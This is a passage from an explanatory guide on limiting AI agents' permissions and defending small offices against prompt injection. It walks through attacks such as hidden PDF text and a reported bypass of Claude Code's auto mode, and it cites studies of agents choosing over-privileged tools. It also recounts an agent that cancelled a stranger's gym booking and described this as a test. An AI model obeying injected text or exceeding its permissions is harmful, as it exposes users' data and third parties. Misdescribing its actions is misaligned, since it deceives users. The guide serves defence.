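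*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people make mistakes in writing. It also warns that a malicious document could lead the update step to loosen the policy. Progent's May 2026 version requires approval for any loosening, which helps only if the approver sometimes refuses. The objection about mistakes in the rules still stands. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls or one that corrupts the agent's written answer.

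*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the permissions that services already offer. It groups tools by their OAuth scopes and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader. The agent submits a plan, and an optimisation program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new permission, much as they would for an app on a phone. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the credentials away from the agent.

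Language models are poor at finding that smallest set. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Dropbox, commercial models reached only 70% to 83% of what Zhu and colleagues call optimality, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope's checks added 1% to 6% to the running time. But MiniScope can be only as precise as the scopes, which don't restrict an email's recipient. A law firm would therefore also need argument rules like Progent's.

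Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions that is enough for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases in which neither of two permissions contains the other. Suppose an agent must find the latest draft of an agreement. One tool reads every document in one matter, and another reads only the titles of documents in all matters. Either tool would work, but software can't rank them until somebody decides which exposure is worse. A law firm would probably choose the first, because a title alone can reveal a secret takeover.

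### A policy for the settlement agent

The fictional firm could write its policy like this:

```
TASK     Summarise the settlement, email the client, record time
USER     The associate
EXPIRES  When the task ends, or after 30 minutes

ALLOW    read_document   in this matter's settlement folder
ALLOW    find_contact    for the client; return name and email only
ALLOW    list_time       for the associate, on this matter
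ALLOW    create_draft    to the client's address on file
ASK      send_email      if it is that draft, unchanged,
                         with no copies or attachments
ALLOW    add_time        for the associate, on this matter,
                         2 hours at most, once only

FORBID   delete, move, share, forward, pay
REFUSE   everything else
```

"ASK" makes the host hold the call until the associate allows or refuses it. The host takes the client's address from the firm's own records, so a letter in the file announcing a "new address" can't redirect the email. The "FORBID" line protects against somebody later adding a broad "ALLOW" rule by mistake, since an engine like Progent checks the forbidding rules first. Without such a rule, the last line refuses those actions anyway.

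Some of these lines need more than Progent's published rule language, which checks the inputs of one call at a time. The host would have to count the time entries, enforce the expiry and trim the contact record itself. The policy also can't ensure that the summary is correct, so an agent could comply with every line and still give the client the wrong settlement figure.

### Agents that choose too much power

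If a policy allows two tools for the same job, the agent may choose the more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three with more privilege, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as connection errors. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model used a more privileged tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

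Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of the scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 failed in fewer than 10%. In the business scenarios, the failure rate ranged from zero for Claude to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Failures were more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

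Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably reduce excess privilege. It made one Qwen model much safer on a test of harmful tasks, but the model's rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool reduced the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at excess privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios with little loss of general ability.

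In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. One scenario asked the agent to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The ordinary tools, rated 3 or 4, used the normal personnel process, while the powerful ones, rated 8 or 9, bypassed it, for example by writing straight to the database.

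The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each of five of the models used a powerful tool at any point. The instruction was to prefer the least privilege and to retry failed tools.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
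| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Labels looked more effective on the original measure, which counts only cases where a model uses a powerful tool too early. Qwen3.5-397B's rate on that measure halved, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the model mostly tried the three ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, it completed 51.1% of scenarios without any powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Irrelevant labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early escalation in any of the eight models, so the information about privilege seems to matter.

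Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure to complete the task, though many partners would prefer an agent that stops to one that edits the ledger as an administrator.

Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. The October test also favoured the instruction, which recommended retrying, because every ordinary tool worked on a second attempt. The instruction would help less when the time-recording system stays down. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but cannot replace it. The safest course for the fictional firm is to leave the administrator's tools out of the agent's inventory.

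### Safe singly, unsafe together

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can try to make the agent send the data out.

The settlement task has all three. The file is confidential, part of it comes from the opposing party, and the summary goes out by email. Removing the opposing party's PDF wouldn't solve the problem, because the correspondence also includes that party's letters.

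A policy can forbid such combinations. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan bases an agent's permissions on the limits of its role, the context of its task, and prohibited combinations. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a ceiling on permissions that takes history into account. Once an agent has read sensitive data, the session stays marked as having done so even if the agent gives up the permission, because the text may still be in the model's context. Sub-agents inherit the mark.

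That ceiling would block the settlement request as written. It would block even the time entry, because it treats changing a record like communicating outside the firm. The looser sample policy fixes the recipient and holds the email for the associate, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove the combination. A stricter firm could limit the agent to writing the summary and have the associate send the email and record the time.

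The same thing can happen across several agents. Suppose the firm also has a billing agent that copies descriptions from time entries onto invoices, and that the client's insurer pays the bills. The settlement agent records "advised client to accept no less than £400,000" in a time entry. A week later the billing agent sends that sentence to the insurer. The settlement agent had no permission to write to the insurer, and the billing agent had no permission to read the advice. Limiting time descriptions to a list of standard phrases would prevent this.

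Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a way to look for such routes in advance. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the reach of their permissions across the organisation exceeds a threshold the organisation sets. It then searches the arrows for risky combinations, including an agent that can approve access for another. Parisel illustrates the theory with an example but does not test it on a working system. For a firm of twelve, a written list of where each agent writes and which agents read there would probably be enough.

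### What the limits cost

A strict policy sometimes blocks legitimate work. Iyer and Babu measure this as the share of tasks that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed and could properly have used. Silverlock expects broad restrictions to block harmless actions along with harmful ones, especially at first, and notes that policy writers may grant too much access to avoid complaints. In a similar case Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants a broad role that nobody revisits.

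Logs can help a firm decide where to tighten or loosen its permissions. Silverlock proposes withdrawing permissions that have gone unused over many successful runs, and considering wider ones where refusals coincide with failed work. A person should make the decision, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Any change should apply only to future tasks, so that an agent can't gain more access during a task by arguing for it.

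Setting up permission limits takes time, especially for tasks that nobody foresaw. Phone-style approval moves some of the work to users. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Users could reduce the number of prompts by writing their own rules. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent borrow extra permissions for a limited time from a budget that refills, with more powerful permissions using more of the budget. They leave open how well this would work.

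The fictional firm can start with one template and add others as lawyers ask for them. If the associate says "and copy in the insurer" halfway through the settlement task, the agent can't do so because the policy allows no copies. The associate has to start a new task that names the insurer as a recipient, which takes a few extra minutes.

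## When a document gives the agent instructions

The sample policy keeps the settlement agent from emailing strangers or deleting files, no matter what it reads. Within those limits, hidden instructions in the opposing party's PDF can still affect what the agent does and writes.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The associate's request, the firm's general instructions and the opposing party's PDF all go into that sequence. The host can put markers around the PDF and tell the model to treat everything inside them as information. But the markers and the instruction are also text, and nothing forces the model to respect them.

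Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed it by setting the structure of the command first and inserting the user's text afterwards, so that the database couldn't read that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same fix doesn't work inside a model. English lacks the strict grammar that separates commands from data in a database language, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

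An agent should follow some of the instructions it finds in documents and ignore others. If a partner's note in the settlement file says to use the revised figures in the second schedule, the agent should use them, but not if the same sentence appears in the opposing party's PDF. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that whether to follow an instruction depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and that today's agents have little reliable information about where instructions come from.

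### Why offices are exposed

Professional offices routinely read documents from outsiders. Law firms have to read their opponents' letters, insurers read claims, clinics receive forms from new patients, and accountants process invoices from unfamiliar companies. Many of these senders stand to gain from what the office does next. They can also hide text by making it tiny or the same colour as the page. A lawyer looking at the PDF won't notice the hidden text, but the program that extracts text for the agent will include it.

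Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes several attacks on office products. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents, collect a company's client list and send it to an outsider through the web search tool. The user only had to ask for a summary. In May 2026 Willison described a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could send data to an outside server when the user opened the message. Neither account mentions a real victim.

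### How often attacks succeed

Models have become much better at ignoring hidden instructions, but the setting still makes a large difference. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

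*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later comparison of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, on the versions available on 17 July 2026. In real use, a successful attack in these scenarios would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked sensitive data, fraud or stolen login details.

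| Product and permission mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (an automated reviewer checks actions) | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permissions bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop. The test therefore provides more evidence about the models than about the reviewer. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded about two-thirds less often with Auto-review than with Full Access.

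Anthropic paid for this test and competes with OpenAI. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and it's hard to say which company that favours. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the browser through the same simple tool, which left out each company's own browser protections. This omission may matter, since OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

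Zero successes in 720 attempts also does not rule out all risk. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But each scenario ran ten times, and counting only the 72 different scenarios raises that limit to about 4%.

Other results for the same generation of models are similar. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

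According to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in late August by tricking Claude Code into running harmful code from a download. He put the success rate at 80%. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. A benchmark contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so a good score doesn't show that an agent will resist new ones.

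None of these tests used a law firm's files. A firm whose agent runs on a current Claude model can reasonably expect it to ignore most hidden text in a PDF. But many firms don't know which model their vendor uses, and the vendor can change it. In his post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He preferred to look for ways to run agents without the data or tools that could cause harm.

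### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because vendors can't protect people who connect tools from different companies. Most offices need a slightly softer rule that lets a session combine all three only if a person or a rule in code must approve anything before the agent sends it out.

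The settlement agent needs both the confidential file and the other side's letters in it, so the easiest thing to restrict is its ability to send information outside the firm. Finding every route it could use is harder than it sounds, as the Notion and Copilot Cowork cases show. A firm should count any tool that contacts an outside server as a route, even one that only fetches a web page or displays an image.

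OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal and small business accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing connections in this way. Willison likes it because it uses fixed rules that hidden text cannot override. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions can still affect an answer's accuracy.

The trifecta describes data theft, but some attacks don't need to send anything out. Hidden text in an invoice might lead an accountant's agent to change a supplier's bank details in the ledger. This attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can edit records, so such tools need a check too.

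### Fixing the plan first

One way to keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions is to choose them before the agent reads any. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call this pattern plan-then-execute. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the settlement summary, the steps would be:

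1. A planning model reads the associate's request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that reads the settlement folder, summarises it, looks up the client's address, creates a draft, sends it and records the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a summary, the interpreter gives the documents to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return text or fill in a form.
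4. The interpreter stores the summary with a tag that records its sources and who may read it. The planning model never sees the summary.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policy and allows or refuses the call.

The quarantined model can't add a step to the program or call a tool, so hidden text in the PDF could at most make it return a bad summary.

Since the plan exists before anything runs, software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues built an addition to CaMeL that does this with rules about the whole sequence of steps. The fictional firm could require

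Always(sent(summary) ⇒ approved(associate, summary)),

which means that the summary never goes out unless the associate has approved it. The checker would reject a plan without an approval step before the agent had opened a single document, and ask the planning model to repair it. Its simplified treatment of loops means that it sometimes rejects safe plans as well.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated test that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The agent with CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which raises the price and probably the waiting time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning.

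The loss of performance is greater for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, which old practice-management software may require. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches in advance for everything the screen might show. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer it down the wrong branch with a false button, without adding any new instruction.

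Some requests don't suit a fixed plan. If a partner tells the agent to do whatever the client asks in their latest letter, nobody can write the steps before reading it.

### Labelling data by origin

Information-flow control handles some of these requests. It lets the agent choose each next step, but labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

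A label records who could have written the data and who may read it. When the agent combines items x and y into a new item z, the host works out the new label. If W is the set of possible writers and R the set of permitted readers,

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

When an agent combines two sources, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Data that an untrusted writer could have influenced is called tainted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply is labeled as readable only by Alex, because he is the only person allowed to read both: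 {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The host won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. The same labels that guard against attackers can therefore also catch an ordinary mistake.

If the planning model read tainted text, everything it did afterwards would be tainted too. FIDES therefore stores such text under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the stored text to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer can be limited to yes or no, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. A clinic's agent could use the quarantined model to check whether a patient's message requests an appointment and, if so, to fill in a booking form. A sender who lies could still cause a false booking, but couldn't make the agent open another patient's record.

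With the policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as genuine, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table shows how the checks affected ordinary work, as the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
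| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Compared with an agent under no checks, the average completion rate across the four task types fell from 84% to 50%. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Accountants who want an agent to pay invoices as written would have the same problem. These results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With OpenAI's later o1, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the checks would probably reduce completion rates less with current models.

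Attackers who know about a defence may also do better than these tests suggest. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers have tested most designs of this kind only against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve defences based on training and filtering looked strong in similar tests until other researchers designed attacks specifically against them and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. When Narisetty and colleagues tailored an attack to Progent, it succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, less often than the standard attack. But they used one style of attack and a small model, so this is only weak evidence that the newer designs will hold up better.

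Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the toolkit treats a source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, so a firm whose vendor uses the toolkit should ask how the vendor labels email attachments.

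### The opposing party's PDF

Suppose the PDF in the settlement file contains hidden instructions to send the firm's notes of advice to the opposing lawyers. An agent with the associate's full login and no further limits might do it. The sample policy would block this because it allows email only to the client's address on file. A system that tracks labels would also block it, without needing a rule written for this task.

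| Item | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Client's address in the firm's records | Firm | Firm |
| Notes of advice | Firm | Firm, client |
| Opposing party's PDF | Opposing party | Firm, client, opposing party |
| Summary of the file | Firm, opposing party | Firm, client |

The firm needs two rules. Nobody outside the firm may influence the choice of tool or recipient, and everyone who receives an email must be allowed to read its contents. The summary can go to the client, because the address comes from the firm's records and the client may read the whole summary. The notes can't go to the opposing lawyers, because they aren't allowed to read them. If the associate asks to copy in the insurer, the host holds the email until somebody with authority decides that the insurer may see the advice.

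This works only if the planning model never reads the PDF. If it does, the opposing party could have influenced everything the agent does for the rest of the session, and the host must block each email or ask the associate about it. Nearly every file in a litigation practice contains letters from the other side, so the associate would have to approve almost every email. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If the associate pastes a paragraph of the PDF into the request, the host will treat it as the associate's own words.

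The hidden text could also corrupt the summary, for example by causing the quarantined model to leave out a penalty clause or give the wrong deadline for accepting the offer. The agent would then send a false summary to the right client, and every label would still be correct. CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack, and FIDES could prevent it only by keeping all tainted text out of the email, which would rule out the summary. The associate therefore has to compare the summary with the draft terms before the agent sends it. It would help if the approval screen showed which statements came from the PDF, along with the text the host extracted from it, because words hidden on the page are visible in the extracted text.

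## Deciding which actions wait for approval

The sample policy lets the settlement agent record time without approval, but requires the associate to approve its email to the client before it is sent. The firm could instead require approval for the time entry, or let the agent send the email without it. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how likely an approver is to catch it.

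### What makes an action serious

An action may need human approval if it can't be undone, sends something outside the office, spends money, has legal effect or reveals confidential information. Some actions meet all five conditions. For example, an email accepting a settlement offer goes to the other side, reveals what the client will pay, legally commits the client to paying it, and can't be taken back.

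*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". A wrong time entry, for example, takes only a few minutes to correct. Its other criteria include whether anything other than the model can check the result, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs to the action. By these standards, a payment that software can match to a signed contract needs less attention than one based on a letter from the opposing party. If a decision has to be made faster than a competent person could review it, human approval is no use, and the firm must either let the agent act alone or keep that action away from it.

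The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), lists four triggers for approval from the Singapore government's framework for AI agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Outlier behaviour is a useful addition for an office. An agent that normally records an hour or two on a matter should need approval before it records nine hours, even if its time entries usually go through unchecked.

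### A cancellation the agent couldn't reverse

It is easy to misjudge whether an action is reversible. In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent, the same software that deleted Yue's emails, to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the top of the list and described this to Andrew as a test. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't add the person back.

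Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. It advises people to review and approve what agents do, particularly when other companies' services or other users are involved. The story comes mostly from Andrew himself, and many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to do this.

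Even so, the underlying problem is common. The booking system let the agent cancel a place but not restore it, and a clinic's appointment system can have the same effect. If an agent cancels the wrong patient's appointment, another patient may take the slot within minutes, and the clinic can't give it back without disappointing the second patient.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether another operation could restore the state before each action fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group would need explicit authorisation. A firm shouldn't assume that its vendor has built an undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Someone in the office should try reversing an action before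 the office treats it as reversible.

### Four tiers

Most office actions fit into four tiers: those the agent may take freely, those it may take but must report to somebody afterwards, those it must ask about first, and those it may never take. A person can still take the actions in the "never" tier. The table gives reasonable starting points for a law firm, clinic or accountancy practice.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
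|---|---|---|
| Read the current matter's file | Run freely | It changes nothing, and the reading list limits it |
| Write a draft email or letter | Run freely | It stays in the office until someone sends it |
| Add a file note | Run and report | Staff can correct it, but colleagues may rely on it |
| Record time | Run and report | Staff can correct it before billing |
| Confirm a routine appointment | Run and report | A fixed template reveals little, and the patient can change the time |
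| Email a client | Ask first | It leaves the office and may contain advice |
| Send an invoice | Ask first | It demands money in the firm's name |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask first, with two approvers | Fraudsters often request this |
| Pay money from the client account | Never | The firm may not recover it |
| Accept a settlement offer | Never | It binds the client |
| Permanently delete a client's record | Never | Nobody can restore it |

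Some general guides are less strict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes sending an email as "recoverable", so the agent sends it and then notifies the user. That may suit a personal assistant arranging lunch, but a law firm can't recover advice sent to the wrong person. Court filings belong with the actions a person must complete, since a lawyer has to review them anyway.

The right tier also depends on where the action takes place. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, lets an agent make changes freely in a development system but requires approval in the live one. Deletions require approval in the development system and are forbidden in the live one. An accountant could similarly let an agent rearrange a copy of a client's ledger but require approval for changes to the original.

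An agent will eventually attempt an action that isn't on the list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which a person decides on any action the rules neither forbid nor allow. The sample policy blocks unlisted actions instead. This stops more legitimate work, but a busy associate doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar request on the spot.

A firm should write its tiers down, because sensible people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model classified 125 actions by coding agents while playing three reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer, but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Human colleagues might agree more or less than that, but two partners with no written list could easily approve different actions.

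### Weighing the cost of asking

For an action that could go in either of the middle tiers, a firm can compare the loss that a gate would prevent with the cost of the interruption. It should ask when

p × d × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the approver notices, L the loss if the mistake goes through, and c the cost of asking. The figures below are invented to show the calculation. The cost of asking is two minutes of an associate's time at £90 an hour.

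| | Client email | File note |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance the approver notices (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if it goes through (L) | £3,000 | £20 |
| Expected loss prevented (p × d × L) | £30 | £0.20 |
| Cost of asking (c) | £3 | £3 |
| Ask first? | Yes | No |

The agent is equally reliable at both tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the loss a mistake causes. With these numbers, requiring approval for client emails would be worthwhile as long as the agent made mistakes in at least one email in 500. For file notes, the agent would have to get more than 30% wrong before approval made sense.

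A firm can't easily measure p or d alone, but it can estimate their product by counting how often approvers catch a real mistake. If they catch a mistake in one of every hundred emails, p × d is 1%. But a low count could mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody is reading the emails.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a rule of the same form for people who review AI drafts while other work waits. A reviewer should check a draft only if the probability of an error exceeds

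θ ÷ (κK),

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ measures how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. When the queue grows, θ rises, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their calculations, a riskier mix of drafts made the queue longer and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore let more doubtful drafts through just when there were more of them. This is a mathematical result about an efficient reviewer, but a law firm at the end of a quarter may recognise it.

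The rule is a poor guide to rare disasters, which is why the "never" tier exists. Suppose an agent pays £400,000 in settlement money, with a one in a thousand chance of sending it to the wrong account. A gate that catches half of such mistakes prevents an average loss of £200 per payment, so it easily passes the test. But it misses the other half, and a firm of twelve might not survive one of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is both irreversible and larger than an institution can accept, detecting or reversing it is not enough, and the institution must withhold the permission or send the action through a separate process that no agent controls.

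### How extra gates weaken the others

The calculation treats d as fixed, but an approver who gets more requests may read each one less carefully. Suppose an associate's agent produces five client emails and forty file notes a day. If only the emails need approval, then under the invented figures, reviewing them prevents £150 of losses and takes £15 of the associate's time. The firm then requires approval for file notes too, and the associate, who now gets 45 requests a day, notices only 20% of mistakes instead of 50%.

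The email gate now prevents only £60 of loss a day and the file note gate another £3.20, while the associate's time costs £135. The firm has nine times as many approvals as before but prevents less than half as much loss, and it spends more on checking than it saves. When an office estimates the cost of a new gate, it should therefore include the extra losses that get through existing gates because reviewers give them less attention.

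Turan simulated this effect with the 125 coding actions. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the best share of actions to send for review in a real office is unknown. The set also contained far more dangerous actions than an office would normally see.

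Several agents may also need approval from the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that need missing information from one busy human. They proved that ranking tasks by looking at each one alone cannot always identify the best question to answer first, because each answer delays the others. They also found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since the answer can arrive while it works. Their model covers questions rather than approvals, but the same reasoning suggests that the settlement agent should submit its email for approval before it records the time.

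*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. At the fictional firm, the agent could stop preparing new client emails once ten are waiting for the same associate.

### When to check a long task

Some tasks have many steps that are individually harmless but depend on each other. If an accountant's agent misclassifies a recurring payment in January's bank statement, it may repeat the mistake in the other eleven months. Checking every statement is tedious, but waiting until the end may mean redoing the whole year.

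Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat deciding when users should check an agent's work as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including travel booking and invoice processing. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the rest.

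The model estimates how long this takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each step succeeds with probability q and the times are the same for every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = K + q^(j−i) V(j) + Σ q^(m−i−1) (1 − q) [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. K is the time for one check. The second term covers the case in which every step was right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from there. The sum covers each possible position m of the first mistake. The user spends D inspecting each step up to the mistake and F explaining the fix, and the agent spends R redoing each step from m to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the cheapest schedule of checks. Less reliable steps lead to more frequent checks.

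Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. For the bank statements, this suggests checking January's carefully before the agent goes on to February's.

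The simulated agents made a mistake in 7% to 12.5% of their steps, so most full runs would have contained at least one. Current agents are probably more reliable on such tasks, so the model would schedule fewer checks for them. The model assumes that the output is clearly right or wrong and that users who check it will find the mistake. But in five of the 40 trials with the first eight people, participants did not find the mistake, in two cases because it was unclear what counted as one.

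The more serious omission for an office is that the model includes only lost time. If the agent emails a settlement figure to the wrong person, the model includes the seconds needed to resend it but not the harm from disclosing it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An office could use the schedule for drafting and bookkeeping, and always require approval for actions it can't undo.

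### Plans, actions, handovers and second approvers

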